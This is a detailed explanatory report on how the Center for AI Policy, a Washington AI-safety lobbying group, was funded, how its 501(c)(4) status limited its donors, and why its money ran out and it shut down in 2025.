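# How the Center for AI Policy was funded, and why its money ran out in 2025

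## What was the Center for AI Policy, and what did its tax status mean for donors?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a small advocacy group in Washington, DC. It began lobbying the US Congress in June 2023 for binding safety rules on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and stopped most of its work in June 2025 for lack of money. It was part of the AI safety field, which tries to prevent AI from causing harm on a very large scale. CAIP said its money came mainly from individual donors, with early help from a grant programme financed by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, turned down its request for funding.

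### From four volunteers to a staff of ten

Most of what the public knows about CAIP's history comes from a May 2025 appeal for donations by Jason Green-Lowe, its second leader. He posted it on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the causes where money and work do the most good. Green-Lowe wrote that four volunteers with no political experience started the group. Thomas Larsen led it at first, and an early CAIP announcement lists him as chief executive and Green-Lowe as legislative director. The group hired its first few professionals in the winter of 2023, and much of the volunteer team left soon afterwards. Green-Lowe became executive director while still drafting the group's model bill, and he also wrote all its funding applications until October 2024. CAIP reached its full size of ten people only in January 2025.

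The group wanted Congress to require private safety audits of the most capable general-purpose AI systems and to set up a small government office that could block a system's deployment if an audit fell short. Its staff mostly met with congressional aides (406 meetings in under two years, by Green-Lowe's count), but they also held expert panels, published policy papers and brought student groups to the Capitol.

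This was lobbying in the ordinary sense. A US non-profit whose main activity is lobbying must choose a tax status that allows this, and CAIP's choice affected who could easily give it money.

### What each status allows

Section 501(c) of the US tax code exempts many kinds of non-profit from income tax. Ordinary charities, including most universities and research institutes, fall under 501(c)(3). CAIP fell under 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" organisations.

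A 501(c)(3) charity may not take part in election campaigns, and it may lobby only within limits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, applies one of two tests. Under the default test, lobbying must not form a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. The IRS judges this by weighing all the circumstances, including the money and the staff and volunteer hours spent on lobbying, rather than by a fixed percentage. A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its exemption and owe tax on all its income.

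Most charities other than churches and private foundations can instead choose a test based on spending alone. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity's yearly lobbying limit under this test is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. It owes a 25% tax on any excess, and it may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period.

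CAIP's own numbers show how tight this would have been. In 2025 Green-Lowe put its minimum budget at about $1.6 million a year. A charity of that size could spend $230,000 on lobbying:

- $100,000 on the first $500,000 of its budget
- $75,000 on the second $500,000
- $50,000 on the third $500,000
- $5,000 on the last $100,000

That is about 14% of the whole. Yet Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, in Politico, reported that CAIP spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, when it was much smaller. A full year at that rate would have exceeded the limit. The comparison is rough, since lobbying disclosures and tax law define lobbying differently, and some of CAIP's work, such as panels on AI and education, might not have counted as lobbying for tax purposes.

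A 501(c)(4) organisation has no such limit. It must operate primarily for the common good of a community, but the IRS lets it do this by lobbying on matters related to its programme, even if lobbying is its primary activity. It may also do some campaign work if this is not its primary activity, though it may owe tax on what it spends on that work. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) makes the same distinction between the two kinds of organisation.

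CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills and two candidates for Congress who had pledged to promote AI safety. A charity could have endorsed some of the bills, but not the candidates.

The founders would also have taken a risk by starting CAIP as a charity and waiting to see whether the lobbying limits became a problem. A charity that loses its 501(c)(3) status for lobbying too much cannot later qualify under 501(c)(4). A group with CAIP's plans had good reason to choose its tax status carefully at the start, or to set up two separate organisations.

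### What the donor loses

The drawback of this freedom is that donors generally cannot deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) groups as charitable contributions on their income tax, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. A business can sometimes deduct such a payment as an ordinary and necessary expense, but separate rules restrict this for lobbying. When a donor deducts a gift, the Treasury in effect pays part of it, and Congress has reserved that help for organisations that accept the limits on politics.

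The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said on its donation page that its tax status gave it more influence on policy but meant that donors could not deduct their gifts. If a donor with a top tax rate of 37% could deduct the full amount of a $100,000 gift to a charity, the gift would cost $63,000 after tax. The same gift to CAIP would cost the full $100,000.

For an individual who cares a great deal about AI legislation, this only makes giving more expensive. Institutions that hold charitable money have a harder problem, because their donors have often already taken a tax deduction and the legal restrictions on charitable funds still apply to the money.

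Private foundations, which usually hold the wealth of one family or company, owe a tax on anything they spend to influence legislation. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, the tax also applies to many grants to organisations that are not public charities. A foundation can avoid it on those grants by exercising "expenditure responsibility", which means vetting the recipient, obtaining reports on how the recipient used the money, and reporting to the IRS. So a foundation could lawfully have paid CAIP to write a research paper, but it could not simply have paid for the lobbying that CAIP existed to do.

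Donor-advised funds face much the same obstacle. A donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The U.S. Code (2023) taxes a payment from such an account to an organisation if the purpose is not charitable or if the sponsor fails to exercise expenditure responsibility, with exceptions mainly for public charities. Many sponsors avoid the work of exercising expenditure responsibility by paying out only to public charities.

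Employers that match their workers' donations also often exclude groups that can't receive tax-deductible gifts. They can check a group against the IRS's list of eligible organisations. Impala, a site that compiles data on non-profits, shows CAIP as tax-exempt but missing from that list.

Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, estimated that the obstacles facing foundations, donor-advised funds and corporate matching put about 38% of US giving out of reach for 501(c)(4) groups. The estimate is best read as a rough guide to practice, since the law allows restricted grants. It also covers all US giving, most of which would not have gone to AI safety regardless of tax status.

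This affected CAIP directly. By May 2025 it was setting up a 501(c)(3) partner organisation. A private donor had promised money for it, but Green-Lowe wrote that IRS delays were holding up the gift. He also reported that one of the funders CAIP was counting on, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had announced that it would put limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

### Who might have paid

Apart from private individuals, a group like CAIP had only a short list of places to ask:

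- Jaan Tallinn: a co-founder of Skype, who led the first investment round in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, a round of $124 million according to the EA Forum.
- Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF): a "virtual fund", in the words of the Survival and Flourishing Fund itself, which collects applications and has independent assessors recommend grants to donors, above all Tallinn.
- Lightspeed Grants: a $5 million grant round of 2023 with Tallinn as main funder, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, as Habryka (2023), in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, explained.
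- Open Philanthropy: the largest funder of AI safety work, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna; it took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.
- Longview Philanthropy: an adviser that investigates grants and recommends them to wealthy donors, with AI among its main subjects, according to the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*.
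- Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF): a fund within effective altruism that makes mostly small grants for work on long-run risks.
- Macroscopic Ventures: a non-profit that gave around $30 million in grants in 2025 and was an early investor in Anthropic, according to the EA Forum.
- Future of Life Institute (FLI): a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies and also makes grants.

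### Why a small circle mattered

The field was narrower than a list of eight names suggests. Tallinn was the main funder of both SFF and Lightspeed, and he also co-founded FLI. Habryka described Lightspeed as "a kind of spinoff of the SFF", and Lightspeed's fastest grants in 2023 came from balances that SFF had already given to its own grantmakers.

Another cluster of funders formed around Moskovitz and Tuna. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked primarily as outsourced staff for the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* (2024) records a grant of about $15.2 million towards Longview's operating costs. The grant means that an applicant who went from one to the other was turning to a closely connected organization, though it does not show that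 Open Philanthropy steered Longview's advice on any particular applicant.

An applicant could still get two independent evaluations from Lightspeed and SFF, even though much of the money behind both was Tallinn's, because none of Lightspeed's evaluators had served in the previous SFF round or was due to serve in the next. Longview Philanthropy says it looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full, and for projects that only donors with a particular profile can support. On paper, a 501(c)(4) group short of large donors fits that description rather well.

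But funders in a small field also watch one another. Habryka, who had worked as a grantmaker at both LTFF and SFF, complained of "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. Meanwhile, the applicant cannot plan or hire with confidence. If its main cost is salaries, a few months of waiting can do as much damage as a refusal.

CAIP had few other sources of money. It had no product to sell, and to protect its independence it took no money from companies that design or build AI software or hardware. CAIP said its support came mainly from "mid-level and major individual donors", several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds. It did not name them. These donors broadened its funding somewhat, but it still relied on large gifts from a limited number of people. Small donors could hardly have replaced them, because CAIP's website took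 gifts of up to $10,000, and it would have needed 160 gifts of that size to cover one year of its minimum budget.

Relying on a few rich people also hurt CAIP politically. Borderlon told readers in Washington that tech billionaires were paying for the new lobbying on AI risk, and quoted critics who called it a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. The article named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed as funders of CAIP and the Center for AI Safety, but didn't say which funder had paid which group. CAIP's launch announcement mentions Lightspeed and private donors, and Green-Lowe lists Open Philanthropy among the funders that CAIP approached without success.

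## Where did its money come from in 2023 and 2024?

CAIP's money came mainly from Jaan Tallinn and from large gifts by a few private donors, whom it did not name. Tallinn gave $288,000 through SFF's 2024 round, the only grant from a named funder for which the amount is public.

### The first money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its first money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. It did not give the amounts in its launch post on the EA Forum, where it already called itself "funding constrained". In the same post, CAIP advertised for a policy analyst and a communications director, but warned that it did not know how many people it could hire.

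The size of the Lightspeed grant is not public. Lightspeed and SFF ran their 2023 rounds at the same time, and SFF published both sets of awards in one table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that Lightspeed settled its amounts first so that SFF would not overfund groups that had applied to both. CAIP does not appear in the table under its own name, but this doesn't disprove its account, because SFF said that the table covered only most of the awards.

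CAIP's tax return gives a better idea of the scale. Most US non-profits file a yearly return, usually Form 990, that shows their income and spending. Impala gives these figures for CAIP:

- Revenue: $673,200
- Expenses: $301,500
- Net assets at the end of the period: $371,700

CAIP's surplus for the period exactly equals its net assets, so it must have started the period with nothing, which makes this its first return. The dates the return covers are less clear. Impala labels the figures "2024 filing year" and says CAIP's fiscal year starts on June 1, which would point to June 2023 through May 2024. But $301,500 looks low for a full year, given that CAIP spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023 alone. The return may cover a shorter period, perhaps only 2023.

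Either way, CAIP at first raised more than twice what it spent. According to an AI-written summary from Impala, each funder provided less than half of the revenue. If that is right and the Lightspeed grant arrived in this period, the grant was less than about $337,000.

### What the press reported

CAIP's funding was in the news by early March 2024. Borderlon's Politico article on the new AI lobbyists had reached readers outside Washington by March 6, when Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, summarised it for a photography newsletter.

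In the spring of 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wrote in *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk* that it did not receive Open Philanthropy funding, "despite our efforts to convince them to fund our work." This contradicts the impression a reader could easily get from the article, that Open Philanthropy was paying for CAIP's lobbying.

The headline's phrase "funded by billionaires" is partly true of CAIP. Tallinn's money helped start it, but there is no sign of money from Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's larger AI policy grants went to other groups. According to Borderlon, it gave the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, more than $15 million in 2023.

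Green-Lowe wrote in May 2025 that journalists had moved on from "an unhealthy interest in our movement's funding sources" to the policy proposals themselves, and he partly credited CAIP's work with reporters for the change. He was asking for donations at the time, so this is a favourable account.

### Private donors in 2024

Green-Lowe recalled that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call. This suited CAIP, which had no fundraiser until that October. It also made the group's income fragile, since losing one such donor could leave it without the money to pay at least one employee.

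Because CAIP did not name these donors, outsiders cannot check how many there were or how much each gave.

### How SFF arrived at $288,000

SFF's 2024 round is the best-documented part of CAIP's funding. Twelve assessors, whom SFF calls recommenders, took part in the second half of the year, and Tallinn was the only funder. Six worked on a main track, three on a "freedom" track and three on a "fairness" track. Half of the twelve agreed to be named, including the bloggers Scott Alexander (main track) and Zvi Mowshowitz (freedom track).

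SFF calls its procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". It works roughly like this:

1. Each recommender states how much value they see in each further dollar for each applicant. Economists call this a marginal utility function. The value usually falls as the applicant gets more.
2. The funder does something similar for the recommenders, stating how much he values letting each of them direct his money.
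3. An algorithm lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender's next slice of money goes where that recommender sees the most value.
4. The recommenders discuss the results and change their numbers, and the simulation changes with them.
5. The funder can make final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender has $100,000 to give. She rates the first $50,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar, the next $50,000 for group A at 6, and the first $50,000 for group B at 8. The algorithm gives $50,000 to A, her favourite, and then $50,000 to B, because she values B's first $50,000 more than A's second. A small award can therefore mean that a recommender likes a group but thinks it needs only a little money, or that the recommender prefers other groups.

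In 2024 SFF also added a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose values are the plain average of everyone else's. Each applicant's total is the sum of the amounts from the three tracks and this recommender.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports the result for CAIP. The table shows it next to the result for the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

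| | CAIP | CAIS Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $185,000 | $1,508,000 |
| Freedom track | $64,000 | $42,000 |
| Fairness track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $39,000 | $71,000 |
| **Total** | **$288,000** | **$1,621,000** |
| Speculation Grant, paid early | $10,000 | $1,120,000 |

SFF pays Speculation Grants before a round ends. CAIP's $10,000 grant guaranteed that recommenders on all three tracks could consider its application. Under a rule SFF set out in 2023, an early grant counts towards the final award if the award is larger. CAIP was therefore due another $278,000 of its $288,000 award.

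### A modest award beside a large one

The CAIS Action Fund received more than five times as much as CAIP, and almost all of the difference came from the main track. CAIP received more than the Action Fund from the freedom track. Both groups lobbied Congress, so the recommenders were willing to fund lobbying.

Timing widened the gap. The CAIS Action Fund got about 69% of its award early, while CAIP got about 3% of its own. Money that arrives during the round is worth more than the same sum afterward to a group that pays salaries every month.

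The sister charity, CAIS itself, received another $1,146,000 in the round. CAIP's $288,000 was small compared with what those two received, but only 21 of the 80 awards that SFF listed were larger. It would pay for only about two months of the budget that CAIP set for 2025.

The split between tracks also suggests that several recommenders gave CAIP moderate support but none championed it strongly. SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, so a big total can come from one or two enthusiasts. CAIP did best under the simple average, receiving 2.3% of the money that the synthetic mean recommender gave out, compared with 1.6% of the main track's money and 1.9% of the freedom track's. The CAIS Action Fund shows the opposite pattern, with 12.8% of the main track's money and 4.2% of the synthetic recommender's.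 The recommenders' views of CAIP are only an inference, since the announcement breaks the awards down by track and not by person.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), SFF also published simulations of what it would have recommended with more money, in the hope that other donors would contribute. With an extra $5 million, CAIP would have received nothing more and the CAIS Action Fund another $140,000. With an extra $10 million, CAIP would have received another $90,000 and the CAIS Action Fund another $290,000.

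Despite the zero, CAIP might have received a small amount in the $5 million case, because SFF published a figure only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's base request. Since $90,000 is below $100,000, it must have been at least 10% of CAIP's base request, so CAIP's base request was roughly $900,000 or less. If so, SFF met about a third or more of that request.

These figures were still discouraging for donors, because even with 50% more money, the recommenders as a group would have put less than 1% of the increase into CAIP.

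### Did SFF give CAIP anything else?

The full list of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has only one entry for CAIP, $288,000 in 2024, so CAIP apparently received nothing in the 2025 or 2026 rounds. SFF also recommended grants in 2024 through a separate Initiative Committee, including $1 million for the CAIS Action Fund and $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute, but none for CAIP.

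The list doesn't show how much Lightspeed gave in 2023, because it leaves out the first instalments of Lightspeed's grants. For example, it shows $6,000 for the company Amodo Design, but Lightspeed awarded it $41,000.

### An appeal on Manifund

In late 2024, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025* on Manifund, a website where people can fund charitable projects directly. CAIP wrote that it had secured enough money to get through the first quarter of 2025 and needed more to keep lobbying after that. It planned to spend most of the money on salaries. CAIP had just hired a development director and said it was working on a plan to find more kinds of donors over the following year.

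With 11 days to go, CAIP was $20,000 short of its minimum goal. Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, commented that he liked the group because it was one of the few in AI policy to focus openly on existential risk and have a concrete plan. He did not donate, citing his limited budget, but urged others to, especially foundations.

It is unclear how much the appeal raised. CAIP's profile on Manifund shows a balance of $0 and no total for past donations. A zero balance could mean CAIP received nothing or had already withdrawn the money. CAIP's later accounts suggest the sum was small.

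### How far the figures add up

CAIP published a short tally with its spring 2025 appeal. Over the previous 12 months, the Center for AI Policy said, it had raised:

- $288,000 from SFF
- $250,000 from one private donor
- $7,000 from smaller individual gifts

That comes to $545,000, almost 99% of it from two sources. The Manifund appeal therefore raised at most $7,000, unless the large private donor gave through the site.

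The tally is hard to reconcile with some of CAIP's other statements. CAIP said it relied mostly on individual donors, but SFF provided more than half of the money in those 12 months. CAIP's description could still be true of the whole period since 2023. Green-Lowe also remembered several six-figure cheques in 2024, but the tally includes only one private gift of that size. The others may have arrived early in 2024, before the 12 months began, or the tally may be incomplete.

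The only overall figure for CAIP's funding is $2 million, an unaudited total that Green-Lowe mentioned later. The SFF grant accounts for about 14% of it. The grant, the private gifts in the tally and all the revenue on the first tax return add up to about $1.2 million, or 61% of the $2 million.

That leaves nearly $800,000 without a documented source. The most likely explanation depends on the period the tax return covers. If it covers only 2023, both the return and the tally leave out the early months of 2024, and a few six-figure gifts from those months could account for most of the money. If it runs to May 2024, the return and the tally together cover almost all of the time CAIP operated up to the spring of 2025, and either the tally is missing some large gifts or the $2 million figure is too high.

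## What happened to its finances in 2025, and what did its public appeals ask for?

CAIP started 2025 with its largest staff and enough money for about three months. By May it had enough in the bank for roughly one month, and Green-Lowe asked readers of two online forums to help keep it open. Two readers reported giving $40,000 between them, enough for about nine days. CAIP stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff.

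### A $1.6 million budget and $150,000 in cash

Green-Lowe estimated that CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year, or $133,000 a month, to keep its team. It had about $150,000, enough to cover 34 days of costs, but he planned to stop work at the end of May. The remaining money would pay staff for unused leave, cover unexpected bills and keep the operations manager on to close the organisation properly.

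CAIP spent about 93% of its budget on salaries and health insurance. Giving up all its events, its office and its other overheads would have saved about $112,000 a year, less than one month's costs.

Only cutting jobs or pay could have made much difference, and Green-Lowe rejected both. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. He argued that they could not work well without policy experts, organisers and a communications director. When CAIP had tried to do without some of these roles, congressional offices asked which part of the public it represented and whom it had consulted about its bill, and it lost credibility if it had no good answer. He could have cut a part-time research fellow, but this would have saved little. He thought a professional fundraiser would raise more money than she cost.

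He wrote that CAIP already paid well below the market rate. It had offered even less in 2024, and the candidates it attracted "tended to have serious and obvious problems."

CAIP had been smaller for most of its existence, averaging about six full-time staff by Green-Lowe's estimate. At the same cost per person, a team of six would have needed about $960,000 a year. CAIP had raised only $545,000 in the previous 12 months, so even returning to its earlier size would not have balanced the budget.

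### How the team outgrew its income

Green-Lowe blamed a sudden change among donors. He wrote that in 2024 he needed about 80 hours to recruit an employee but only about one hour to raise the money for that person's salary for a year, so he hired suitable people as quickly as he could find them. In 2025, funding fell by more than half. He insisted that bad planning did not cause the crisis, because the size of the team had seemed "modest and conservative" when he chose it.

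This is only partly convincing. The $545,000 would have covered about four months of the minimum budget. If CAIP's income was once enough to pay for ten people, it must have fallen by about two-thirds. Green-Lowe put CAIP's total funding at $2 million, or about $1 million for each year it operated, so the full team cost far more than CAIP had raised in an average year.

The timing was also risky, because the team reached full size in January, when the Center for AI Policy had secured money only through March. Green-Lowe was counting on new gifts within a few months. His experience in 2024 gave him some reason to expect them, but he had little time to adjust if they didn't come.

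### Five possible rescuers

By May, eight funders had turned CAIP down or not responded, according to Green-Lowe. He named five others that might still provide a significant amount before the end of the year.

| Source | Obstacle | Expected timing | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Very strong competition | Decision in June | No public sign of a grant |
| SFF | New limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups | Payment in September or October | No award listed |
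| Siegel Foundation | Early talks, with no agreement to accept an application | Late 2025, if at all | No public sign of a grant |
| Private donor | The gift was for a new charity that still needed IRS approval | Unknown | No public sign of the gift |
| Manifund project | Dozens of competing projects | Unknown | Apparently $100 of a $400,000 goal |

CAIP had money until the end of May, but even if SFF agreed to fund it, the payment was unlikely to arrive before September. Keeping the team from June through September would have cost more than $530,000. Green-Lowe warned that even if all five sources gave close to the most he could reasonably hope for, the money would barely cover the year and leave nothing for 2026.

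SFF was still willing to fund 501(c)(4) groups in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $772,000 for the CAIS Action Fund, less than half of its 2024 award, and $516,000 for Encode, another advocacy group. SFF recommended $34.33 million in total, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, so a shortage of money doesn't explain CAIP's absence from the list. That absence is also weak evidence of what the recommenders thought of CAIP's work, because CAIP had laid off most of its staff before the money was due, and it is unclear whether it kept an application open.

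The private donor's gift would have covered only part of CAIP's costs. In a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, Green-Lowe estimated that a charity could take over about 40% of CAIP's work. If costs were spread evenly across that work, the charity's share would be about $640,000 a year. CAIP would still have needed the other $960,000 from donors willing to fund a 501(c)(4).

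### The Manifund project

The fifth source was a new appeal on Manifund, for a three-month project on the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy planned to brief congressional staff, lobby for several bills and run a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a simulated emergency. It chose the subject partly because in December 2024 four senators from both parties had introduced a bill to create an office that would review AI systems for these dangers.

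The appeal had three funding levels:

- **$50,000:** an expert briefing, a tabletop exercise, and some meetings and publications
- **$250,000:** a reduced version of the project, with less contact with Congress and federal agencies
- **$400,000:** the full project

The project was also a way to keep CAIP open, and CAIP told donors that it would extend the organization's runway through September. The money would pay core staff salaries for three months, and $400,000 is almost exactly three months of CAIP's minimum budget.

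Manifund is a charity, so it can pass only a limited amount to 501(c)(4) groups. In the comments on *Please Donate to CAIP*, the LessWrong copy of Green-Lowe's appeal, a Manifund representative promised to fit at least $50,000 within that limit if CAIP raised that much on the site, but could not promise to handle the full $400,000. The representative also said Manifund "hadn't spoken with CAIP previously", although Green-Lowe had listed it among the funders that CAIP had approached without success. Green-Lowe may have been counting the late-2024 appeal, which relied on donations from visitors to the site.

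The new appeal seems to have failed. CAIP would have received nothing if it raised less than $50,000, and Manifund's *Biosecurity*, a page on a development copy of the website, shows the project with $100. That copy may be out of date, but CAIP's profile on the main site shows no pending offers either.

### The appeal on the two forums

Green-Lowe posted the same text on the EA Forum and LessWrong. He wrote near the top that CAIP would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days. Most of the long post was about CAIP's work, model bill and staff, and the details of its finances came at the end. He asked readers to give through CAIP's website, contact him about large gifts or support the Manifund project.

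He also said CAIP would use the money to follow up on 15 proposals it had submitted for the annual defence and spending bills, which Congress has to pass. It planned to lobby for a bill protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, and to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in the autumn.

Green-Lowe expected strong AI legislation to pass only after a mass movement formed or a disaster shocked Congress into acting. He wanted CAIP to have a bill and good relationships ready when that happened, but donors could not know how many years they might have to support CAIP. He also warned that some employees were already looking for other jobs, with his encouragement, so the organization would probably have to replace people even if the appeal succeeded.

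The post was the first of seven in Green-Lowe's series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. In his summary of the series, he called it "partly a fundraiser" but mostly an account of CAIP's work. In the later posts, he argued that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research.

### How readers responded

One LessWrong reader, evidently Michael Dickens, gave $10,000, and another gave $30,000. Dickens had praised CAIP on Manifund in 2024 without donating. He now guessed that CAIP was the best place for an extra dollar, mainly because he knew of only one other group, CAIS, that had written AI safety legislation. He still wondered why institutions weren't funding CAIP, and he worried that it might close anyway or struggle to raise money every year because it couldn't shrink.

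CAIP never published a total for the appeal, so other readers may have given privately.

Several people who knew the group vouched for it. On the EA Forum, a government relations professional who had met Green-Lowe but never worked with CAIP praised its "strong, experienced team". A past collaborator wrote on LessWrong that CAIP was among the best organisations of its kind in Washington, and recalled a congressional staffer responding "that's terrifying" to a demonstration of AI risks at a CAIP event.

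Another LessWrong reader liked CAIP's proposals but did not want to donate alone, because relationships in Washington take years to build and a gift would be worth much more if CAIP survived. The reader wanted a "compact" in which nobody paid unless the total reached a certain amount. Green-Lowe pointed to the $50,000 minimum on Manifund and offered to run a similar campaign with a higher one. The existing minimum could not have reassured such a donor much, because it would have kept CAIP open for only about 11 days.

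The most serious objection on LessWrong concerned adverse selection, in which the options that well-informed buyers leave behind tend to be worse than they look. A commenter argued that large funders usually know more than the public about an organisation and have strong reasons to keep their criticisms private, so a small donor should hesitate if all of them had passed on CAIP. The commenter made an exception for donors who knew why the funders had declined and disagreed with them, or who had enough information to judge for themselves, but few readers of a fundraising post could have met either condition.

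A reader on the EA Forum looked for evidence of CAIP's achievements and found them hard to verify. Few of its staff had ever posted on the forum, and the reader thought it would be strange if a new account could raise $1.6 million by announcing that the group was about to close.

Green-Lowe conceded that CAIP perhaps should have posted earlier. He had not expected to raise much from the public and had turned to it as a last resort. But he denied that CAIP had been silent. It had published a weekly newsletter, held public events and sent donors an annual report, and he would have taken any doubtful donor to a meeting. In March 2024 he had sent this reader a 15-page document that estimated CAIP's effect in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe. The reader replied that the first comment might have been too harsh, and put more of the blame on funders who keep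 their reasoning private.

Both were partly right. Anyone could look up CAIP's model bill or the congressional press releases that quoted its endorsements. But Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence was that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their bills. Forum readers could not check this because he would not name the offices, since naming them would break Washington's norms.

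### The shutdown

In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus told CAIP's newsletter subscribers that the group was "shuttering operations due to a lack of funding". In their last normal week, the staff had finished estimating what the model bill would cost businesses and government, and had published an article calling for AI companies to share a common approach to testing. Kraus wrote that new donations might still revive CAIP, but it was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future."

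*The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported CAIP's closure in the same week that another advocacy group, the Alliance for Secure AI, launched. CAIP closed during a major fight over AI law, while Congress was considering a ban on state AI regulation.

The Center for AI Policy said on its donation page that it had kept a small reserve to continue reviewing important federal bills in confidence and to support the Policy Advocacy Network, a group of college AI safety teams that it had launched in March 2025. Small donations would now go towards the network and related projects.

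To restart its main work, CAIP wanted about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000. That was about 13% more per month than the minimum in Green-Lowe's appeal, but it matched the $1.8 million annual budget CAIP had stated on Manifund. It was also far more than CAIP had raised in the year before it closed. A donor would have had to pay for the six months in advance, and probably for a partly new team.

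There is no public sign that anyone had done so by December 2026. The newsletter directory Reletter lists only one issue of *AI Policy Weekly* after the farewell. That issue appeared a month later, recommended another newsletter called *The Output* and described CAIP's operations as "paused".

Tristan Williams, the former research fellow, compiled CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group. He reported that several people were excited by the idea of a "CAIP 2.0", but no organisation appears to have publicly claimed to be CAIP's successor.

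## Why did Open Philanthropy and other funders say no?

Open Philanthropy told CAIP that its lobbying record was not strong enough to justify a grant. Most of the other funders gave less detail and said they preferred other groups.

No funder appears to have published its own account of the decision. Green-Lowe published the letters in June 2025, in the last post of his series, so outsiders have seen only the correspondence he chose to share. He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week beforehand. Several corrected factual errors, but he wrote that none of the corrections changed his main point.

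### What Open Philanthropy and Longview wrote

Open Philanthropy decided not to fund CAIP shortly before April 2025, after months of correspondence. In its final email, it praised CAIP's thinking on policy and progress with policymakers, then explained its decision.

Open Philanthropy said no partly because money was scarce. It applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) groups, because "heightened sensitivities" and the tax rules limited what donors would give them. It wrote that several organisations were now doing great work in AI safety advocacy, but there were too few donors to fund them all. CAIP's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, did not meet Open Philanthropy's bar.

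Open Philanthropy also had doubts about CAIP itself. It thought CAIP could develop detailed policy ideas and, to some extent, educate policymakers and build grassroots support, but an ordinary charity could do all of that. CAIP had given up tax-deductible donations so that it could lobby freely, but Open Philanthropy doubted its "political aptitudes" and judged its lobbying record better than it had first thought but still too weak.

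Green-Lowe complained that the email contained no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy publishes six considerations for its AI governance grants: theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Green-Lowe could connect the email to three of them at most. He wanted to know how many bills CAIP should have edited, or meetings it should have held, for $2 million. Still, the email was the most specific of the institutional refusals, and it identified the part of CAIP's work that had not convinced the funder.

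Longview Philanthropy wrote that CAIP was "doing good work" but that it saw "more promising opportunities in AI policy than our donors are able to fund." After completing several other investigations and talking to its most reliable donors, Longview did not expect to find money for CAIP before the end of the year, though it would consider recommending the group later. Longview says it attaches numerical predictions to the grants it recommends, but Green-Lowe could not find out whether it had made any for CAIP.

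### LTFF, SFF and Macroscopic

LTFF had already turned CAIP down in March 2024, saying in a form letter that it had too many applications to give feedback. Private donors were still giving CAIP large sums then, so LTFF's refusal can't explain why CAIP's income fell in 2025.

Green-Lowe tried for a long time to learn the reason. One LTFF fund manager had worked at CAIP until February 2024. By Green-Lowe's account, this manager thought that political advocacy in general was unpromising and that CAIP was not getting the results he wanted. He repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. A second manager said he knew too little about CAIP to have a strong view.

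A third manager gave Green-Lowe more concrete criticism when they talked in April 2025. He thought CAIP was publicly mixing up unreliable AI in critical systems with AI that deceives people and kills everyone. He worried that CAIP had given up clarity and honesty for political influence, or soon would. Green-Lowe says he pointed the manager to three recent articles in which CAIP wrote openly about existential risk, and that the manager did not address them.

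The manager's worry had some basis. CAIP held eight congressional briefings on subjects including education, cybersecurity and the workforce. It saw the briefings as a way to interest staffers who had never thought about AI safety, but a donor who cared only about extinction could reasonably see them as a distraction.

SFF did give CAIP a grant, but some of its anonymous recommenders gave CAIP little or nothing. Their comments, which Green-Lowe quotes without dates, probably explain why. One was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me." Another had seen too many excellent US policy groups to fund them all. Some thought other groups had caused more policy changes, but did not name the changes.

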